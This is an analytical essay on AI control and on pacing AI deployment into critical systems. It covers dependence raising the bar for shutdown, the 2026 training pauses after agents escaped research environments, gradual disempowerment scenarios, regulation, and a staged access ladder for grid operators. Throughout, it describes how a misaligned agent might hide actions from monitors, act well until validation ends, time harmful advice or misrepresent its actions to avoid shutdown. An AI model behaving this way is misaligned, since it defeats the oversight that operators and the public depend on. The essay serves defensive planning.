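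Dependence also raises the amount of evidence a manager needs before switching the agent off. Let q be the probability that a suspicion about the agent is correct, H the harm that stopping it now would prevent if so, and D the cost of doing without it. Stopping is worthwhile if q × H > D, so q has to be above D / H. Suppose H is £10 million. In the first month, doing without the agent might cost £50,000 in overtime, so a suspicion with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of being right would justify stopping it. If five years later the cost has risen to £3 million in late payments and emergency staff, the manager would need to be more than 30 per cent sure. A misaligned agent that hides what it does would benefit from this higher threshold even if its access never grew, provided it did its job well for long enough that the institution came to depend on it.

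Withdrawing a model is even more disruptive when many organisations use it. One company that loses its agent can hire temporary bookkeepers or switch to another supplier. If a developer had to withdraw a model from a thousand companies on the same day, they would all compete for the same bookkeepers. The developer could reduce the disruption by bringing back the previous model, if that model didn't share the unintended goal.

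### The CrowdStrike outage

No one has yet had to withdraw a widely used AI model in an emergency, but many organisations have lost a piece of shared software at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, which crashed and often couldn't restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix most of the machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. CrowdStrike said ten days later that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were running again.

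Some organisations managed by hand in the meantime. Many family doctors in England lost their appointment and records system, and the National Health Service told them to use paper records and handwritten prescriptions. Staff at some airports wrote out boarding passes. Delta Air Lines had much more trouble, partly because its crew-tracking software couldn't catch up with all the changes. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at $500 million.

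A clerk can write a boarding pass by hand, but a room full of clerks would struggle to work out where thousands of pilots and cabin crew are and which flights they may legally work. Delta's difficulty suggests that manual work is a good fallback for tasks one person can do alone but a poor one for coordination that has developed around software. AI agents that schedule staff, route deliveries or balance stock would be doing that kind of coordination.

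The outage was also easier to deal with than a misaligned model would be. Everyone could see the crashes within minutes, and the fix was to get the same product working again. If a model were misaligned, customers would have to do without it until they had a replacement they trusted, and some might doubt that anything was wrong.

### The pauses of 2026

AI developers use their own systems heavily, and in 2026 two of them deliberately stopped some of their work. OpenAI did so after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and again in September after a research model got onto the internet through a configuration error. It mostly stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for how well it performs. Anthropic postponed pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

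| Pause | What stopped | Whether it has ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned RL run, for longer | The largest run restarted on 28 August, with some small experimental runs still on hold on 1 September |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Yes, on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | No, and it won't start before January |

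The summer pause was narrower than the headlines suggested. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's first response to the attack was broader. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), within days it stopped running frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. On 18 August, a significant number involving its Astra model were still waiting, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

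OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and got out onto the live internet, and OpenAI says it repaired the flaws before it resumed training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that even after the pause, OpenAI will train its frontier models offline until better safeguards justify reconnecting them, but does not specify those safeguards.

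Anthropic had also held back some work in the summer, halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Unlike those measures, its November delay was not prompted by an incident, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that smaller-scale research continues, that the company may extend the delay, and that it has put off the general release of some models until it can better detect misuse.

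Neither company has said how much the pauses cost. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. Anthropic is moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks a significant delay given the competition.

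The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical about Anthropic's delay, because no outsider saw the original start date or will see when training begins, and Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day. The doubt about dates is fair. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a prospectus filed in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the blogger accepts that the schedule changed in some way.

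These cases show that a developer can stop a large part of its AI work within days and start it again. But they are an easy test of withdrawal, because the developers had the experts they needed and no customer is reported in these accounts to have lost a model it already used. Stopping did little harm compared with the harm OpenAI feared, so D / H was small. OpenAI has since set a very low threshold for pausing after the most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A hospital could adopt the same rule for an AI that drafts letters, but hardly for one that ran its intensive care unit, unless nurses could take over within the half hour.

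Even a developer can lose the ability to stop its systems. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. It would then have to keep some models running to switch others off safely, which would be a serious problem if the models shared a goal. Staff also can't pause activity they don't see. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

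### Two accounts of failure through dependence

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two kinds of failure that, unlike break-ins and stolen money, require AI to be extensively integrated into the economy.

His first scenario is a gradual one, in which goals are misspecified across a whole society because machine learning works best on measurable goals. Police want less crime, for example, but a system can more easily reduce the number of reported crimes. As AI systems take over more reasoning and decisions, society gets better at reaching the measured goals, and people gradually lose the ability to correct the difference between those goals and what they want. Anyone who tries will be working against many systems that do well under the existing measures, and there may be no moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong.

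The second scenario is sudden. Training happens to produce some systems that seek influence, and they behave well because that gains them influence. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes several of them to stop working as expected, or creates conditions where good behaviour no longer gains them influence. Their failures make the shock worse, which causes more systems to fail. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. People couldn't recover by turning the systems off because they would need the same systems to get through the emergency.

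CrowdStrike's faulty update showed that one fault in shared software can stop many services, but the software had no goals, and there was no wider emergency that day. Christiano's second scenario also requires AI systems to be running essential services when the shock comes. If they mostly write advertisements and summarise meetings, they can all fail at once without much harm.

Kulveit and colleagues go further than Christiano's first scenario by arguing that people could lose control even if each AI system did roughly what its designers intended. In their view, institutions serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without people. AI could remove the second reason, which has always applied.

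One argument is that firms need people both as workers and as customers, since about 60 per cent of American GDP goes to pay for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI does most of the work, wages largely disappear, strikes lose their power and households have less to spend. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. People might still be richer than today but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI operations would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

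Culture has had a similar limit, because beliefs and customs need people to carry them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly consume what is published, a harmful idea could spread without needing its human followers to survive. Kulveit and colleagues give a minor example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on a moody, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data for later models, and other companies' models can now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting.

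Lastly, the state depends on citizens for taxes, work and military service. Kulveit and colleagues attribute part of the spread of schooling and political rights to this dependence. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. A government that raised its money by taxing AI companies and used machines to keep order would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

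Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. A government that tried to protect jobs would face companies with more money to spend on influencing officials and the public, and voters who got their news from the companies' systems. The ability to withdraw AI would disappear once no institution gained by withdrawing it, even if nobody seized power. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

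### Whether the people in charge would let it happen

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, agrees that most people could lose influence this way but doubts that everyone would. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition doesn't force these owners to give property to AI systems, because they can compete just as well by letting AI manage their money. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%.

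The objection is strongest for the state. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps some dozens of people control them. If developers have solved alignment, each of these people can have a truthful AI adviser that knows far more than they do and would tell them if their competition was leading to disaster. Such a small group, dealing with one another repeatedly, should be able to agree to stop. The critic therefore expects power to end up with a few people, and guesses that cases where everybody loses despite solved alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The process would also be gradual, leaving time to understand it and respond.

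The critic then makes the best case for the other side and finds it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for particular customers. People prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies supply those. Companies still sell truthful advice, but fewer and fewer people want it. Those who do also tend to use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

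Both versions of the objection depend on trustworthy advice, so they are much weaker if the adviser is misaligned. Such an adviser could tell a minister that withdrawing AI from the tax office would cause chaos, and after ten years without trained staff, this might well be true. The minister could not easily tell honest advice from self-serving advice, because both would recommend leaving the system on.

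Relying on a later response has a similar weakness. Gradual change gives people time to learn, but meanwhile the clerks leave and withdrawal becomes harder. Good advice to a few leaders would not restore the choice to anyone else, since a hospital that had lost its manual procedures would still be without them.

### Authority passes more slowly than tasks

In Shulman's takeover scenario, AI systems do most of the work of AI research while people can still retrain them or shut them down. People can keep authority well after they hand over the tasks, and there is reason to expect that they will. An organisation can hand over tasks one at a time and measure the saving from each, but the right to command usually rests on law or ownership, and the people who hold it would have to agree to give it up.

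A company could therefore have no human bookkeepers while its finance director still had the right to switch the agent off. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same position in government, where politicians would officially decide but would rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws, and even explain existing law. The period after AI takes over the work but before it takes over the authority is useful, because people who still have the right to stop a system don't first have to win it back. But if the company can't pay its suppliers without the agent, the director would badly disrupt the business by switching it off.

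Some people may also give up authority on purpose. Lotz reports that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand it over safely to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender free will to AI, and disputes the reporting. The critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* thinks that refusing to hand control to a truly aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent. That might be right if anyone could establish that an AI was aligned. People who misjudged an AI's alignment could correct the mistake only if they had kept both their authority and enough people who could do the work.

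## Pacing deployment into critical systems

An electricity company that hasn't handed its switching over to AI still has the staff and authority to run its network themselves. Most banks, hospitals and armed forces are in a similar position, and each has to decide how quickly to give AI more access. Going slowly limits what a misaligned system could do with the access it is given, and keeps these organizations able to operate without AI. It does much less against a system that breaks in or gets staff to act on its behalf.

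### Slowing development and slowing deployment

People who want AI to slow down may mean pacing development, which is training more capable models more slowly, or pacing deployment, which is connecting existing models to organisations' systems more slowly. In the simple model of the two routes to access, the pace of deployment mainly affects d, the chance that a system succeeds with access people give it. The pace of development mainly affects how fast a rises, where a is the chance that the system succeeds with access it acquires.

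Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) is about AI development rather than deployment. It calls for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. None of these measures would stop a hospital from connecting today's models to its drug records.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is also about development. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China. AI companies would have to be open about everything except their model weights. But the plan favours wider deployment. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises it as slowing down while spreading AI broadly, and says GDP might still double every year. An economy could hardly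 grow that fast if power companies and factories used AI only for advice, so the plan seems to imply giving AI far more delegated access than organisations do today.

A grid company or a hospital can pace its own deployment of AI without asking anyone. Slowing AI development takes agreement between a few companies and at least two governments, but compliance is probably easier to check, because large training runs need large data centres. Nobody can easily count the permissions that AI agents have inside another country's banks. Deployment and development overlap at AI companies, where staff can start using a new model on the day it finishes training.

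### What the existing rules require

The advice on permissions from Stix and colleagues applies to any sector. It includes least privilege, regular reviews, and checking whether one failure could set off others.

The most specific advice for industry is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine security agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and operational technology is the equipment and software that run physical processes, such as a water plant's pumps. The agencies say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. They advise operators to send data out to an AI system without giving the AI standing access to the control network, and to limit its active control unless a person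 is involved. They also advise testing the AI away from live equipment first, and deciding in advance how poor its output must be before operators return to conventional control.

Their list of risks covers attackers, bad data, models that become less accurate over time, invented answers and overreliance, but not a system with goals of its own. Sending data out one way would still protect against such a system, but a rule for going back to conventional control might not, since a misaligned system could keep its output looking good.

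Six agencies from five countries followed in May 2026 with guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It does name goal misalignment, with the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during tests or misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to increase access and autonomy in phases, and to reduce both after failures. But they observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some organisations have already gone beyond this advice.

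One of their recommendations is weak against misalignment. They suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a human only when the stakes are high. If the approving agents ran on the same model as the requesting agent, they might share its unintended goal.

Financial regulators have long had rules for software that acts by itself. Since 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that exceed preset limits. That check would block such orders from a misaligned trading agent as well as from a faulty one. The Bank of England expects large banks to keep a list of their models and have independent staff validate them. Validation should catch a model that is often wrong, but not one that behaves well until validation ends. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied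 since January 2025, requires financial firms to plan how they would leave a technology supplier they depend on. A bank that had to stop using a supplier's misaligned model would need such a plan.

The EU's AI Act counts certain uses as high-risk, including safety components in electricity, gas and water supply, credit scoring, and AI in many medical devices. Providers of these systems must assess foreseeable risks, keep logs, and make sure a person can oversee and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them. In July 2026 an amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, such as electricity supply and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the duties would not cover the company's invoice agent, because paying suppliers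 isn't on the list.

The AI Act also excludes military systems. A 2023 US Defense Department directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it covers only weapons, so it would not apply to an agent that planned supplies or drafted orders.

| Rules or advice | Who has to follow it | Whether it considers a misaligned system |
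|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues' framework | Nobody | Yes, as one trigger for loss of control |
| Joint guidance on operational technology | Nobody | No |
| Joint guidance on AI agents | Nobody | Yes, by name |
| Financial rules | Banks, brokers and other financial firms | No, though some limits would hold against one |
| EU high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of the listed systems and products | Not by name, though logs and a means of stopping the system would help |
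| US directive on weapons | The US armed forces | No, it deals with failures and enemy interference |

Some binding law addresses loss of control, but it applies to AI developers. Stix and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to report loss-of-control incidents, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which attributes the risk partly to misalignment. The binding rules for organisations that run critical systems were written mainly to deal with faulty software.

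### A ladder for a grid company

A company that runs a region's high-voltage lines, balances supply and demand, and can open or close switches at substations might give an AI agent access in four stages. The agent would first only read data, then give advice, then make reversible changes within limits, and finally act alone behind physical interlocks. The company should grant more access only when it could cope with the worst a hostile system could do with that access. The agent's good behaviour so far is not enough, particularly since Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

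**Read only.** The company copies its measurements to the agent through a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, and the agent writes reports. A misaligned agent could leave a failing transformer out of a report. It could also learn where the network is weakest, which would be dangerous if it could pass this on, so its computer should have no internet connection. Before letting the agent give advice, the company should test whether the limit holds by paying an outside security team to try to send a command back through the link. Engineers should also compare the reports with their own inspections and include some planted faults, though this only tests whether the agent is useful.

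**Advise.** The agent recommends switching plans, and controllers (the staff in the control room) decide whether to carry them out. A misaligned agent could save a harmful recommendation for a storm, when nobody has time to check it properly. It could also make hundreds of ordinary plans slightly worse, or argue that it should have direct control. The company can check every plan with a conventional simulator, which grid companies already use to test whether the network would survive losing any one line. The simulator has to use data that the agent can't change.

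The company should also plant unsafe recommendations among the real ones to test whether its controllers reject them. If they reject all of 59 planted recommendations, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that they would miss fewer than one in 20, because controllers who missed one in 20 would catch all 59 only 4.8 per cent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that they would miss fewer than one in 100 would take 299 planted recommendations without a miss. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment, who rarely refused a dangerous command, would have failed this test almost at once. Even a perfect score is evidence only about the kinds of bad advice that the test's designers thought of.

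**Reversible changes within limits.** The agent can now adjust batteries and voltage settings itself, shifting up to 50 megawatts at a time. As with the invoice agent's payments, a limit on each action does little to limit the total. Twelve 50-megawatt changes in the same direction within an hour would add up to 600 megawatts, about the output of a large generating unit. A conventional controller should therefore limit how far the agent can move the network from the plan that people approved.

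Even with a limit on the total, the agents of many companies could do harm together if they ran on the same model. Continental Europe's grid keeps enough fast reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. If agents at 60 companies each moved 50 megawatts in the same direction at once, they would use up those reserves. Each company would see only a small, permitted change, so a regulator would need to know which companies used which model.

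The company also has to test whether the changes are reversible. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had broken an Australian gym's booking rules to reserve classes for its user. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the assistant also took another customer off a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. On a grid, controllers can put a switch back in its old position, but they can't undo the harm to a patient whose home ventilator lost power in the meantime. Before granting the agent more autonomy, the company should switch it off without warning, several times and in bad weather, and have controllers reverse its changes by hand within a set time.

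An AI agent could act within seconds and without approval if physical interlocks limited what it could do. An interlock is a device that blocks a dangerous action whatever command it receives. For example, one kind stops a switch from connecting a power line while a repair crew has the line earthed. Interlocks limit a misaligned agent only if nobody can reprogram them over the network.

Interlocks and similar devices mostly protect equipment and workers. When a protective relay disconnects an overloaded line, it saves the line but cuts off customers who have no other supply. A misaligned agent could therefore black out a city by repeatedly triggering devices that were working correctly. But those devices would still prevent much of the lasting damage. A utility with intact transformers can usually restore power within hours or days, while replacing a large transformer can take more than a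 year.

It is hard to say what evidence would justify this last stage for a general-purpose agent today. Grids already have devices that act without human approval, but each does one narrow job and can't plan around a restriction. An operator that wants more automation could add more of these devices instead of moving the agent to this stage.

Other critical sectors would need different limits. A bank can sometimes recall an ordinary transfer but often can't recall an instant payment, so an agent that makes instant payments needs a low daily limit from the start. In a hospital, an agent could draft prescriptions for a doctor to approve, and an infusion pump with a fixed maximum dose would act as an interlock. Weapons have almost no reversible stage, because nobody can take back a strike. Armed forces could use the earlier stages for maintenance and supplies, but for weapons an AI would only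 give advice, and even that could be dangerous if commanders had only seconds to judge it.

### Ways around the ladder

The ladder controls only the access that the grid company knows it is giving. CISA and its partners report that some industrial equipment now comes with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. They advise buyers to demand details of these features and the ability to switch them off. Otherwise, a company that had kept its own agent at the advice stage might install a controller whose manufacturer had already put another AI system in direct control.

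Some AI systems could affect a grid without the grid company having any say. A firm that let AI schedule 430,000 home car chargers of 7 kilowatts each would give it control of about 3,000 megawatts of demand when all were in use. A grid regulator might see that firm as an ordinary app company.

Several agents at different stages can have more power together than any of them has alone, like the three agents that shared the invoice agent's work. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent without access to something sensitive may have the authority to approve another agent's access. An agent can also influence another by writing something the other reads. Parisel proposes a score for such combinations, based on how far apart two resources are in an organisation. Two resources in different divisions score 0.5, and two in the same division score 0.125 or less.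 The score can as much as double if the resources are sensitive.

Suppose a planning agent can only read measurements and write work orders, while a switching agent reads both the work orders and control-room data. Work orders and control-room data belong to different divisions, so the planning agent's potential influence on the switching agent is at least 0.5. If the company's threshold is 0.5, it would treat everything the switching agent can do as part of the planning agent's reach, and the planning agent would need the same scrutiny as the switching agent. The method finds possible routes of influence but doesn't show that an agent could use them. Parisel illustrates it with an example organisation, so we don't know how many false alarms it would raise in a real one.

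A supplier might also replace the model behind an agent that has already earned its permissions. The new model should go back to an earlier stage, because the evidence about the old one may not apply to it. Similarly, US medical regulators let a manufacturer make significant changes to an authorised AI device without a new review only if the changes follow a plan the regulators authorised beforehand. In an emergency, a company might also let the agent skip a stage, for example if it is short of staff in a storm. It would be safer to decide in advance who can allow this and when the extra access expires.

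None of these precautions covers a system that gets in from outside, for instance with a controller's stolen credentials.

### What going slowly would cost

The most direct drawback of slow deployment is that people miss out on benefits. CISA and its partners give a fictional example in which a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25 per cent and reduce maintenance costs by 15 per cent. But that system needs only sensor readings and maintenance records, so the company could have it at the read-only stage. Much of what AI offers hospitals, such as a second opinion on a scan, also requires little access. People lose the most from giving AI more access slowly where the benefit depends on AI acting quickly, as it might when balancing wind power and batteries from one second to the next.

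Suppose that letting the agent act alone would save £20 million a year compared with having it advise, and that a major blackout would cost £5 billion. The saving is worthwhile only if acting alone adds less than 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of such a blackout. To show this from experience with 95 per cent confidence, companies would need about 750 years of combined operation without a major blackout. Even then, the company could learn little from that record about an agent that was waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm. It would have to rely on evidence about the limits on what the agent can do, and if that evidence is weak, it is reasonable to forgo the £20 million a year and wait.

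Another objection is that staff who rarely use AI won't learn to recognise its mistakes. This is a good argument against banning it, but not against the ladder, which lets controllers work with the agent from the first stage. The company can also let the agent propose actions on a simulated network, where controllers can see what it would have done. Moving too quickly, however, erodes manual skills, which CISA and its partners also warn about.

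Slow deployment could also lead to a rushed catch-up. If models keep improving while companies hold back, the gain from connecting them grows. A crisis or a change of government could then lead many companies to grant broad access at once, with untested controls. This is a serious objection to simple delay, because a company that just waits three years learns nothing. The ladder answers it only if the company uses the time to install one-way links and interlocks and to publish the evidence it will require for each stage. With fixed criteria, the company could also expand permissions quickly if the evidence were good.

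The criteria could be wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. A regulator that wrote the 50-megawatt limit into law might find years later that it should have limited the combined total of all companies using the same model. Regular reviews would reduce this danger. A company can also loosen a limit more easily than it can stop depending on an agent after the staff who could replace it have left.

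Competition makes waiting harder in some sectors than in others. A grid company usually has a regional monopoly and won't lose customers to a rival that lets AI run its switches. A bank might lose customers to a faster bank, though a regulator can impose the same limits on both. Armed forces have the strongest reason to hurry, because an opponent's restrictions are hard to verify. They also have reason to keep some limits even if the opponent doesn't, since a weapon that might not obey is of little use to a commander. That reason is stronger for direct control of weapons than for planning and intelligence, where an army might accept an occasional bad recommendation for the sake of speed.

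Perhaps the most important objection is that a capable system could acquire the access that companies refused to give it. This is partly true, so slow deployment is not enough by itself. In the simple model with d at 0.30 and a at 0.60, halving d through slower deployment made little difference. If companies also halved a by making their systems harder to enter, the total would fall from 0.72 to about 0.41.

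Many of the measures on the ladder would lower both. One-way links, devices that nobody can reprogram over a network, and staff who can work by hand protect a grid whether the intruder is a misaligned AI or a criminal, and whether or not the company uses AI. Companies should therefore not wait until they adopt AI to put these measures in place. The same goes for requiring staff to phone the supposed sender of an unusual request.

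In December 2015 attackers took remote control of equipment at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The distributors had not given any AI access to their systems, so slower deployment of AI would not have protected them. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within hours.
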